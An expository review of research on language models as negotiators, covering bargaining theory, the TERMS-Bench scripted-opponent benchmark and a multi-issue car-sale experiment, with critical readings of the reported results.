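# Language-model negotiators facing unfamiliar rules and adversarial counterparts

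## How negotiation is scored, and what makes a rule or opponent unfamiliar

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict look for terms that each of them prefers to no deal. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models negotiate. These programs learn to produce text from a very large stock of existing text, in a stage that developers call pretraining. The other party, the counterpart, may be a person, a second model or a simple program. Most written bargaining follows familiar habits, and a model can do fairly well by following them too. It is less clear what a model does when the rules are new, or when the counterpart lies, stalls or refuses to concede. It might give away too much, fall for a trick, or work out a sensible reply. Telling these outcomes apart requires some terms from economics.

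### One price

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 120 for a used camera and the seller will take no less than 80. These limits are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The prices between 80 and 120 form the zone of possible agreement, where both parties prefer a deal to no deal. Its width, 40, is the total gain available. If they settle at 95, the buyer gains 25 and the seller 15. The buyer's surplus share is 25/40, or 0.625, and the seller's is 0.375.

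Individual rationality, the minimum one can ask of a negotiator, means never accepting terms worse than your own reservation value. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives a breach a utility of minus infinity in its formal model. The rule matters most when no price suits both sides, as when the camera's seller needs 130. The right result is then to walk away, but neither party can see this directly because each knows only its own limit. About 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generated were of this kind. A model that accepted every offer would have a perfect deal rate in those scenarios, even though none of them should end in a deal.

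### Several issues at once

When parties negotiate only a price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Most real negotiations cover several terms, which means the parties can increase the total value they share. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard laboratory version, in which two players divide fixed quantities of a few items. For example, they may be neighbouring campers dividing food, water and firewood. Each player has private point values for the items, and its score is the total value of the items it gets.

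Suppose Ann and Ben are negotiating over two issues. The first is worth 70 points to Ann and 30 to Ben, and the second is worth 30 to Ann and 70 to Ben. They each get 50 points (35 + 15) if they split both issues evenly, but 70 if Ann takes all of the first and Ben takes all of the second.

| Deal | Ann | Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues in half | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Each takes the issue it values more | 70 | 70 | 4,900 |
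| Ann takes the first issue and half the second | 85 | 35 | 2,975 |
| Ann takes everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. The half-and-half split is not efficient, but the other three deals are. These include the one that leaves Ben with nothing, so efficiency alone is a poor guide to whether a deal is reasonable. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the efficient deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without agreement. In the table, this Nash bargaining solution is the trade at 70 each. For the camera, it is a price of 100, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 25 × 15 = 375 at a price of 95.

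*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the general calculation. Let *a* and *b* be the two parties' weights on the issues, each set adding up to 1. The largest joint payoff comes from giving each issue to the party that weights it more, so it equals the sum of max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ), and an equal split gives each side half. For Ann and Ben the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, or 0.7 each. With identical weights the best equal result is 0.5 each, and with completely opposed weights it is 1. The formula no longer holds if both parties want the same outcome on an issue, and then there may be no single agreed optimum to score against. In practice, Ann also does not know Ben's weights, so she has to work out the trade from his offers and messages.

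### When giving way is a mistake

A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards the counterpart's position. Concessions should not be counted as weakness, because they give up some of the gain from a deal to make a deal more likely. If failing to reach a deal is worth zero, a negotiator's expected gain is the chance of a deal multiplied by the average gain when a deal happens. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring on this decomposition.

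Whether a buyer should concede depends on how likely the seller is to accept each offer. The earlier buyer, with a limit of 120, might have a 40% chance of success with an offer of 90 and an 80% chance with an offer of 100. The lower offer is then worth 0.4 × 30 = 12 on average and the higher one 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the buyer should raise the offer to 100. If a different seller would accept 100 only half the time, that offer is worth 10 and the buyer should stay at 90.

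Judging it therefore requires a reference policy, a rule for choosing moves that the evaluator can compare with the model's. One option is the best reply to the particular counterpart, which an evaluator can compute exactly only if the counterpart follows a known program, as in the TERMS-Bench price negotiations of Zhang and colleagues. Another is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses an equilibrium for supply contracts in which rational parties agree within two rounds whenever trade is worthwhile. The best move can differ between the two standards. For example, a buyer facing a seller that always gives in earns more by holding out than by following the equilibrium.

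In practice, conceding quickly doesn't reliably secure deals either. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, and the most accommodating buying style had both the lowest share of the surplus and the lowest deal rate. The most successful seller opened far above its cost and then came down in measured steps. With only five models, this correlation may be fragile, but it counts against the idea that conceding at least secures a deal.

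### Four ways to be unfamiliar

Zhang and colleagues' framework separates the counterpart's policy, the protocol, the private information and the payoffs. Any one of the four can be unfamiliar to a model while the others are familiar.

The most obvious source of unfamiliarity is the counterpart's behaviour. The camera seller might raise the price after every offer or pretend to be desperate. Counterparts that aren't hostile can also be unfamiliar. Davidson and colleagues expected even an ordinary rival model's messages to fall outside what a model knows from training. When models negotiated with each other instead of with copies of themselves, Claude 2's agreement rate fell from 0.61 to 0.50, although the other models' rates rose.

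The protocol is the rules that set who may move when, which offers are valid, what the parties learn and how the talks end. A buyer used to haggling may face a seller who can make only one final offer, or a system in which both sides submit sealed prices.

Changing only who knows what can matter just as much. Davidson and colleagues limited their negotiations to ten rounds. When they did not display the round number, two copies of GPT-4 would get close to agreement, for example at rents of $900 and $1,000, and then move towards the middle in ever smaller steps without reaching a deal. Displaying the number raised GPT-4's agreement rate by almost 50% but made little difference to the weaker GPT-3.5.

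Finally, the payoffs may be unusual. For example, a landlord and tenant may both want a three-year lease. A negotiator that assumes conflict on every issue will offer a compromise of eighteen months and make both worse off.

### Why nobody can certify that a situation is new

It is hard to confirm that a rule or opponent is unfamiliar to a model, because nobody outside the companies that develop most leading models can inspect the training data. Open data would not fully solve the problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, for reworded copies of test questions, and estimated a natural rate of 4 items in 10,000. Training models on reworded copies at that rate raised their scores by 10 to 11 percentage points on questions from the same test that had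 no copy in the training set. A model may therefore do better on a question it has never seen because it was trained on similar ones.

Many negotiation tasks have close variants. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces one widely used multi-party benchmark to classroom exercises from the 1980s, and models may well have read about similar exercises under other names. It also reports that results on the benchmark vary with the choice of model and set-up, which makes studies even harder to compare.

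Researchers use substitutes for unfamiliar rules and opponents. They write scripted counterparts, whose offers follow a fixed program that the model cannot see. They rename the issues, or remove the name and story from a well-known game. They also hide a rule and watch whether the model discovers it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tests a trained seller on a wider range of budgets than it trained on, and against buyers from several stages of training, whereas it had practised against only one. Those buyers all come from a single training run, though, so they probably resemble one another more than unrelated opponents would.

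The most thorough substitute is to invent games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that assembles new two-player betting games from random parts and writes a rulebook for each. The paper says that freshness "rules out memorizing a game's solution." General knowledge of bluffing or planning can still carry over, and the study is designed to measure that transfer.

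### Two rival expectations

Pretraining on enough text may give a model general strategic reasoning that it can apply to rules and opponents it has never met. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for this from tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Models adjusted to unpredictable opponents, and different models developed distinct styles although they had presumably been trained on the same literature. The argument is suggestive, but it relies partly on the models' written explanations of their own moves. Few games have been written about more than the prisoner's dilemma, so newly generated games are better evidence. The ranking of ten models on the betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues largely held on six other new games, one of them a negotiation. However, a ranking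 can stay the same across games even if every model performs worse.

The other expectation is that models reproduce typical, agreeable bargaining and do badly against atypical opponents. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agent* (2025) calls this "shallow pattern-matching instead of strategic reasoning". Bergemann and colleagues blame pretraining, which in their view rewards fluency and agreeableness. Davidson and colleagues worried that developers may instil an honesty ill-suited to bargaining when they later tune models to human preferences.

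*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that models rely on recall rather than reasoning. The model it tested answered perfectly on textbook games with familiar names. Given only tables of payoffs, the model came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, counting the best of four attempts. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut the 34% to 10%. Simply choosing the action with the best worst case succeeded in 72% of the same two-action games. However, the model had only 9 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 broke even against equilibrium play in the invented betting games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, so recall may explain a good deal about weak models but much less about strong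 ones.

If general reasoning transfers, a new rule or an unfamiliar opponent should make a model perform slightly worse everywhere. If models instead imitate typical bargaining, they should do well until the counterpart behaves unusually, and then fail badly.

### The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024

Early results looked like the second pattern, but they are now dated. Davidson and colleagues tested 2023 models on rental agreements. On the length of the lease, where both sides wanted the same thing, a perfect deal was worth 1 to each. Playing against copies of themselves, Claude 2 averaged 0.61 in the deals it closed, GPT-3.5 0.78 and GPT-4 0.99. Any deal below 1 is dominated, meaning that another deal would suit both sides better. This is probably what Bergemann and colleagues meant when they later wrote that models on this benchmark often accept dominated offers. When models could trade one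 issue against another, they scored barely above the 0.5 that comes from splitting every issue equally. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, had models haggle over 930 Amazon products and told the buyers to quit rather than exceed their budgets. All fourteen buyer models finished with a net loss, after first bids that averaged between 81% and 100% of budget. Some of this poor performance came from confusion rather than bad strategy, as one small model mistook itself for the seller in 99% of its conversations. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran with 2025 models, breaches of a model's own limit had fallen below 1% where a deal was possible, helped by a prompt that spelled out the check.

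One result from Xia and colleagues remains more relevant because it shows why play that rarely comes up in training is poorly tested. If nearly every counterpart in training opens near the middle and answers a reason with a reason, a bad reply to any other kind of counterpart goes unpenalised and unnoticed. Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much a well-chosen opponent can gain against a strategy beyond what equilibrium play would yield. As the seller, ChatGPT had come out ahead of every buyer model in the benchmark. Xia and colleagues then let a script set the buyers' prices, starting at half the budget and rising in equal steps to the full budget, while the models wrote only the accompanying sentences. All seven buyer models that used the script captured more than 100% of the available surplus, so the seller lost money across its sales. The script's opening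 offer was 40% of the list price, while the average product cost the seller about 51% of the list price.

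## Scripted opponents with hidden types: the TERMS-Bench price negotiations

TERMS-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues built at Stanford in 2026, uses a script as the opponent, whereas the Amazon haggling benchmark used one to set prices on the models' behalf. Language models bargain over a single price with a program whose reservation value, urgency and temperament are hidden. The models know the protocol but not the formulas behind the program's offers.

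### How the script bargains

A negotiation lasts up to ten rounds, with prices between 0 and 100. The model buys in half the negotiations and sells in the other half. On its turn it can make an offer, accept the counterpart's latest price or end the talks, and it can attach a message. The rules forbid moving back from an earlier offer. Before the first round, the simulator draws the counterpart's reservation value, urgency (between 0 and 1) and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

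Take a scripted seller that will not go below 50. Each new price follows this rule:

next price = last price − λ × (last price − 50) + random noise

Here λ is the fraction of the remaining distance that the seller gives up at each step. It equals 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency, plus 0.10 for a conciliatory seller or minus 0.10 for an aggressive one, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the buyer's recent concessions. For a neutral seller of urgency 0.5 facing a buyer that does not move, λ is 0.26. Without noise, this seller's price falls from 80 to 72.2, 66.4 and 62.2, and reaches 56.7 after five steps. A buyer that concedes quickly loses both by offering more and by slowing the seller's concessions.

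The script never accepts a price worse than its limit. For any other offer it computes a score:

score = 6 × gain + urgency − 2 × (1 − √(round/10)) + effects of the model's recent moves

The gain is the distance between the offer and the script's limit, as a fraction of the price range. A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into a probability of acceptance. The neutral seller has a 43% chance of accepting an opening bid of 60 and about a 75% chance of accepting the same bid in the last round. It has a 30% chance of accepting an opening bid of 50, which leaves it with no gain.

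The script can also walk away, but only from the halfway point onward and while the model's latest offer is worse than the script's limit. The script's first price is partly random so that a model cannot infer the limit directly from it.

The program first fixes its decision and its price. It then picks a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing), and GPT-5.2 writes a sentence or two to match. This text never changes the price, and neither does anything the model writes in reply, because the formulas use only the model's offers.

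### Three regimes and six families

Every negotiation belongs to one of three regimes. The overlap regime has a zone of possible agreement, typically about 25 points wide. The urgency-shift regime keeps the same limits but raises the counterpart's urgency. In the no-deal regime, the seller's limit lies above the buyer's.

The counterpart also comes from one of six families, which share the formulas above but use different settings. The model is never told which family it faces. Four families cover the combinations of two properties: how strongly the script's behaviour depends on the model's recent offers, and whether its words reveal its stance. The other two families are STOCHASTIC, which adds a lot of random noise to prices and words, and ADVERSARIAL, which draws an aggressive stance 80% of the time and always sends hostile, pressing messages.

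| Family | Reaction to the model's recent offers | Words | Price noise | Average surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDID | Weak | Informative | Low | 0.57 |
| TACITURN | Weak | Uninformative | Low | 0.64 |
| EXPRESSIVE | Strong | Informative | Moderate | 0.58 |
| STRATEGIC | Strong | Uninformative | Moderate | 0.62 |
| STOCHASTIC | Medium | Noisy | High | 0.63 |
| ADVERSARIAL | Strongest | Always pressing | Low | 0.52 |

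The last column averages the overlap results of nine recent models, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

An ADVERSARIAL counterpart is hard to negotiate with because it responds badly to both large and small concessions. Suppose an aggressive seller of average urgency faces a buyer that raises its bid by 10 points a round. In the CANDID family, this seller still gives up 6% of the remaining distance each round. In the ADVERSARIAL family, the penalty reduces λ to zero and the price stops falling, apart from noise. But the script counts any step of less than 10 points as rigid, and rigidity makes an aggressive ADVERSARIAL counterpart much less likely to accept. An offer that would otherwise have a 50% chance of acceptance has only a 23% chance. The right step size therefore depends on the stage of the talks, since small steps keep the counterpart's price moving and large ones make it more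 likely to accept.

The models' average share against ADVERSARIAL was 0.52, only about 0.1 below what they took from the two families with uninformative words. Part of that gap is not due to poor play, because even a perfect player would probably earn less from a tougher opponent. A program that concedes at a fixed rate of 30%, however, did slightly better against ADVERSARIAL (0.400) than against any other family. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is consistent with the formulas, under which large concessions avoid the penalty for rigidity.

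The good results against STOCHASTIC are less impressive than they look. A scripted seller cannot raise its price once it has lowered it, so it holds its price when the noise pushes upward, but the buyer keeps any discount when the noise pushes downward. The noise can therefore only help the model. Two of the fixed-concession programs also did best against STOCHASTIC, though they do not reason about uncertainty at all.

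### Nearly every deal closes, on very different terms

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on the same 1,800 negotiations each, 100 for every combination of regime and family. They ran each negotiation once, with reasoning effort set to maximum for models that had such a setting. For comparison, they added three simple programs that give up 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. They helped the models by instructing them to infer the counterpart's type and concede gradually, and by warning them that large early concessions invite exploitation.

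The main score is surplus efficiency, the average surplus share across all negotiations where a deal was possible, with failures counted as zero. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.694, which is its deal rate of 0.993 times its average share per deal of 0.699.

| Negotiator | Deal rate where possible | Share per deal | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
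| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Program conceding 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

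Every model except GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the deal rate is a very poor measure of how well they bargained. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, closed the most deals but had the lowest efficiency of the twelve stronger models. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, failed to close one in twenty possible deals but got the best terms in the rest.

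GPT-4o-mini lost far more by conceding too little than by conceding too much, the opposite of what people usually fear. In one negotiation, it was selling with a minimum price of 30.9 to a buyer that would have paid up to 51.6. It opened at 90, refused to lower its price, and broke off after a single counter-offer with the message "I cannot accept a price below my minimum threshold." Across the whole test, it ended 65% of its negotiations itself.

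Similarly, of the three programs, the one that gave way fastest earned the most. The 1% program made nearly all its deals by accepting the counterpart's price, so its own stubborn offers achieved very little.

Efficiency also depended heavily on how hard the negotiation was. Zhang and colleagues grouped the negotiations by difficulty, using features such as the width of the zone of possible agreement and the counterpart's stance. Efficiency fell by 27% to 58% from the easiest group to the hardest, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.45 and dropped to fifth place in the hardest group, behind models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B.

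### Do the counterpart's words lead models astray?

Zhang and colleagues found that all 13 models earned less against CANDID and EXPRESSIVE, whose words reflect their stance, than against TACITURN and STRATEGIC, whose words reveal nothing, even though the models could have ignored the words. The difference in efficiency, called the cue penalty, ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5 and was statistically distinguishable from zero for nine models. The researchers' interpretation is that warm words draw the models into conceding too much, and pressure makes their play brittle.

 

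However, each family had its own random draws of stance, urgency and opening price, and every model faced the same draws. If CANDID and EXPRESSIVE happened to get tougher counterparts, all 13 models would do worse against them, whatever the messages said. The fixed-concession programs provide a check because they respond only to prices. The same subtraction on their published results gives a penalty of 0.039 for the 10% program and 0.033 for the 1% program, not far from the models' median of 0.044, but only 0.002 for the 30% program. A good part of the cue penalty may therefore be due to chance, and the agreement among the 13 models is weaker evidence than it seems.

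Removing the messages altogether is a better test. In one experiment, GPT-5's efficiency against counterparts with the same hidden types was 0.522 with messages and 0.558 without. The difference stayed between 0.02 and 0.04 when the researchers told GPT-5 more about how the counterpart worked. GPT-4o-mini did very slightly better with messages. In a separate run without messages, Claude Opus 4.6's efficiency rose from 0.670 to 0.706 and Grok 4.20's from 0.588 to 0.630, with deal rates almost unchanged. Both gained about 0.06 against ADVERSARIAL, although that figure is rough because there were only 40 negotiations per family.

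So the counterpart's words probably lead strong models to accept slightly worse prices rather than lose deals. The effect is small compared with the differences between models. The opponent also doesn't respond to what the model says, so the test can't measure any benefit of warmth between two agents that can both respond to it.

Zhang and colleagues report a second, smaller penalty in the families where guessing the hidden type should help most. It is less convincing than the first because no single model's result was distinguishable from zero, and two of the fixed programs show a penalty of about 0.02, compared with a maximum of 0.029 among the models.

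### Reading the counterpart, and using what is known

In every round, the models also reported their estimates of the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. The recent models' estimates of the limit were off by 11 to 13 points on average, about half the width of a typical zone of possible agreement, so they were of limited use for setting a price. These models identified the correct stance 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options.

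For every frontier model, the combined error in its estimates stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds. The models may well have failed to learn from the counterpart's offers. But easy negotiations end early, so later rounds contain a growing proportion of difficult ones, which would also keep the average error high. More accurate estimates did not reliably bring better deals. Grok 4.20, for example, had the most accurate estimates but only middling efficiency.

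To find out where the money went, the researchers computed a reference policy, which they call an oracle. It knows the script's formulas, updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and works backwards from the last round to find the best move. They then split each model's shortfall against the oracle into three parts:

- Inference is what the model gains when it receives the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden type.
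- Uncertainty is what it gains further when it learns the actual type.
- Control is whatever gap remains after that.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from better information, so its weakness was in choosing moves. The stronger models gained little from correct probabilities about the opponent's type but a great deal from knowing the type for certain. The negative figure for Claude Opus 4.7 means that it beat the oracle once it knew the type. The oracle as the paper defines it still has to infer the type, so the last step of the comparison changes the information as well as the player. This makes the control figures for strong models hard to interpret. The paper adds to the difficulty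 by sometimes describing the oracle as having full information.

Without messages, GPT-5's efficiency was 0.558. It rose to 0.610 when the prompt contained the script's equations and the settings of all six families. Naming the family did not improve this. Adding the counterpart's urgency and stance raised efficiency to 0.636, and adding the reservation value raised it to 0.967. GPT-4o-mini's efficiency was 0.201 with no extra information and 0.182 with all of it.

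A strong model can thus exploit a plain fact about its opponent almost perfectly, but it gains much less from formulas it would have to use to calculate a plan. GPT-5 gained only about 0.05 from a written description of the opponent's entire program, which bears directly on how far reasoning in context can replace experience.

Advice on strategy helped more. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrite GPT-5's strategy instructions after practice negotiations. The final version recommended opening ambitiously, making small, shrinking concessions, and accepting early when the counterpart's offer is already very good. On 1,800 new negotiations, GPT-5's score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, on a scale that also rewards walking away from impossible deals. This closed 38% of the gap to the oracle. Some of the shortfall therefore came from default habits that a page of text could change.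 GPT-5 also became choosier and closed fewer deals, but better terms on the deals it did close more than made up for the lost ones.

### Walking away and keeping to the limits

The models made almost no mistakes in the no-deal regime. Twelve of the 13 never closed a deal there, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in about one case in 600. Seven models committed no serious rule violation in any of their 1,800 negotiations. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, with a serious violation in 2.06% of its negotiations.

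These violations occur mostly in no-deal negotiations, where the pressure to find a deal is greatest. Qwen offered or accepted a price beyond its own limit in about 6% of these negotiations and never did so in others. GLM-5.1, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also broke their limits only in no-deal negotiations, at lower rates. Most of these offers did no damage, because the scripted opponent never goes past its own limit, so a deal is possible only if the model overshoots by the whole gap between the two limits. A human seller might have noticed the weakness and kept pushing.

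Most of the leading models also rarely walked away when no deal was possible. Claude Opus 4.6 ended only about 6% of its no-deal negotiations itself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 8%. In the rest, they kept bargaining until the scripted opponent left. This did no harm here because extra rounds carried no penalty. GPT-4o-mini ended all of its no-deal negotiations, but it deserves little credit for this because it also walked away from half of the good deals.

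An extension of the test charges models for delay. Seven models each started with $100 and went through 50 purchase periods in a row, paying $8 per period and $1 per round of talks. Five of them finished with between $380 and $443 on average. Grok 4.20 ended with $110 and went bankrupt in one of its four runs, and GPT-4o-mini ended with $21 and went bankrupt in two. With only four runs per model, small differences mean little. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the successful five, so its habit of waiting for the other side to leave did not ruin it even when rounds cost money.

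The ranking also changed little when Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial limits with ones based on the price histories of 831 Amazon products and showed the models each product's usual price. The zone of possible agreement shrank from about a quarter of the permitted price range to little more than 1%. Across eleven models, the rank correlation with the original results was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Opus 4.6 still ranked first, with a score of 0.710. Some weaker models scored lower than before, including Qwen3.6-Plus, which fell from 0.604 to 0.492.

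No model closed an impossible deal on the Amazon prices, but the design makes such deals easy to avoid. Whenever a deal is possible, the buyer's limit is at or above the product's reference price and the seller's is at or below it. In no-deal cases the order is reversed. A buyer that sees a reference price above its own limit can therefore tell before the first offer that no deal is possible. The stable ranking is good evidence that the results don't depend on one artificial price scale. But the opponents followed the same script, so the ranking is not evidence about how models would do against other opponents.

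### The same style against every family

Each model bargained in much the same way whichever opponent family it faced. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five styles, from those that open high and hold their ground, such as Claude Opus 4.6, to those that refuse, such as GPT-4o-mini. No model changed style between families. In closed deals, a model's share of the surplus varied less than half as much across families as it did between models.

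The models may not adapt to their opponents at all, but the evidence does not establish this. Five of the six families contain the same mix of stances, so a model that adjusted perfectly to each stance could still show the same average in all five. Under the formulas, a model should adapt, because firmness makes a conciliatory counterpart more likely to accept and an aggressive one less likely. Comparing each model's offers to these two kinds of counterpart would therefore be a better test.

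Some models left themselves little chance to adapt because their negotiations were too short to reveal much about the opponent. When Doubao was selling and made the first offer, its negotiations lasted 2.1 rounds on average, compared with 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.0 for GLM-5.1.

The urgency-shift regime is another way to look for adaptation, since it changes only the counterpart's urgency. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 0.644 to 0.676 when the counterpart was more urgent. The program that concedes 1% can't detect urgency, but it improved by about as much, from 0.256 to 0.290, because an urgent script concedes faster. Claude Opus 4.6 gained about twice as much, from 0.670 to 0.738, which may reflect some real adjustment.

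Twelve of the 13 models captured a larger share per deal as sellers than as buyers, with the largest gap, 0.136, for Claude Opus 4.7. The two roles are nearly symmetric in this game, so a negotiator that reasoned purely from the rules should do about equally well in both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed the idea that sellers ask high more firmly than the idea that buyers bid low, but they could not rule out an effect of the price range itself.

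The transcripts need careful reading as evidence of style, because a model can sound accommodating and still capture the whole gain. To illustrate a model that drifts towards the other side's number, the paper describes GPT-5.4 selling with a minimum price of 17.8 to a buyer with a maximum of 29.7. After seven rounds of polite concessions, GPT-5.4 closed at 29.72. The paper puts its share of the gain at about zero, but by the paper's formula the share was 100%, because the buyer paid the most it could.

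### What a fixed opponent leaves out

The scripted counterpart is generous by human standards. If a buyer knew a neutral seller's limit and offered exactly that every round, it would get a deal by the fifth round about 92% of the time, and the seller would gain nothing. The published scores imply that the oracle takes roughly nine-tenths of the available gain, so a share of 0.6 is a large shortfall in TERMS-Bench even though it is more than half. People often reject lopsided offers, so a model that learned to make them against this script might lose deals with people.

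The test also covers only one price, so it cannot show whether a model finds trades between issues. The counterpart may pressure or flatter the model, but the instructions for writing its messages forbid new factual claims, including lies about rival offers or deadlines. Developers have released stronger models since the spring of 2026, so the scores no longer reflect the best models available.

The ADVERSARIAL family is also limited because it wasn't designed to beat a particular model. Its settings stay fixed, and it never searches for a model's weaknesses, which is the kind of search that exploitability concerns. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studies exploitability in auctions, markets and public goods games, where players choose how much to pay into a common pot. These games are simple enough to compute the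 equilibrium, and the paper compares the models' results with it. The paper also tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models systematically departed from equilibrium. They conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes.

That conclusion is harsher than the TERMS-Bench results support, and the choice of measure may explain part of the difference. In the standard public goods game, the equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, which leaves them all worse off than if everyone had contributed. Free riders can exploit a player that contributes, but that player does well among other contributors. Losses to an opponent that tries to exploit the model are therefore better evidence of exploitability than distance from equilibrium. As a remedy, *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* proposes training the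 model against adversarial opponents and copies of itself.

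## Opening offers and anchoring: a car sale with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) tested whether models find trades between issues, which TERMS-Bench left out. They used a car sale in which a buyer and a seller have to settle ten terms, and gave some of the negotiators a list of the other side's priorities. The list did little to help the negotiators who received it, and the final price mostly followed the first price that either side named.

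### Ten terms and two private scorecards

Four of the terms are numbers: the price, the delivery time, the down payment and the trade-in allowance for the buyer's old car. The other six are choices: model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and whether accessories come with the car. Each side has its own permitted range for the numbers. The buyer can pay $20,000 to $45,000 and the seller can accept $25,000 to $55,000, so they can only agree on a price between $25,000 and $45,000.

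Each party scored a contract by multiplying every term by a private weight and adding up the results. The simulator drew new weights for every negotiation, but buyers always preferred a lower price and sellers a higher one. Reported scores run from 0, the worst contract in a party's own range, to 1, the best. Cosentino and colleagues set the reservation value at that worst contract, so nearly any permitted deal is better than walking away. The experiment therefore tests how well the parties trade rather than whether they reject deals below their reservation value.

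Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, played both buyer and seller, and the experiment was repeated with DeepSeek-R1. There were 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, in which neither party, only the buyer, only the seller or both saw the other's priorities. A list sorted these priorities into critical, important and flexible, without giving the weights. It came with blunt advice to use the other side's critical items as leverage and to offer just enough to get its agreement. By contrast, the general instructions told both parties that "Making a deal is important!" and urged them to take reasonable offers seriously.

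### Informing the seller helped the buyer

| Who saw the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint welfare | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Joint welfare, the sum of the two scores, rose slightly as the parties knew more. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is about three times its standard error, while the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

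These averages leave out failed negotiations, which rose to 22% of the talks when only the seller was informed. If each failure counts as zero, informing only the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's from 0.57 to 0.56, so neither side benefited. The failure rates are noisy, though. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the uninformed condition for a second experiment, 5% of the talks failed instead of 13%. With DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070, lowered the seller's by 0.016 and left the failure rate about the same. The list clearly didn't help the seller, but it is less certain that it did harm.

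The seller mostly lost ground on the choices. When the buyer and seller wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers did not make up for this on price. The average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did. Yet price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility, while the choices made up more than half.

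Cosentino and colleagues picked a car sale because models know the setting well, which should keep confusion from spoiling the results. But the familiarity may also have skewed them. In an ordinary showroom, the customer picks the car, the two sides argue about money, and the salesman has no personal stake in the colour. The instructions in this study gave sellers such stakes, yet they still behaved much like ordinary salesmen. Familiar habits overriding unusual payoffs may therefore partly explain the weak result for informed sellers.

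### What a concession bought

To find out what happened to the advantage, the researchers had a language model read the negotiators' reasoning text and extract what each believed about the other. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time about which terms mattered most to the seller and which direction the seller preferred. That is a modest result, since they had the list in their prompt. Uninformed negotiators also beat chance, but some preferences are easy to guess, such as a buyer wanting a lower price.

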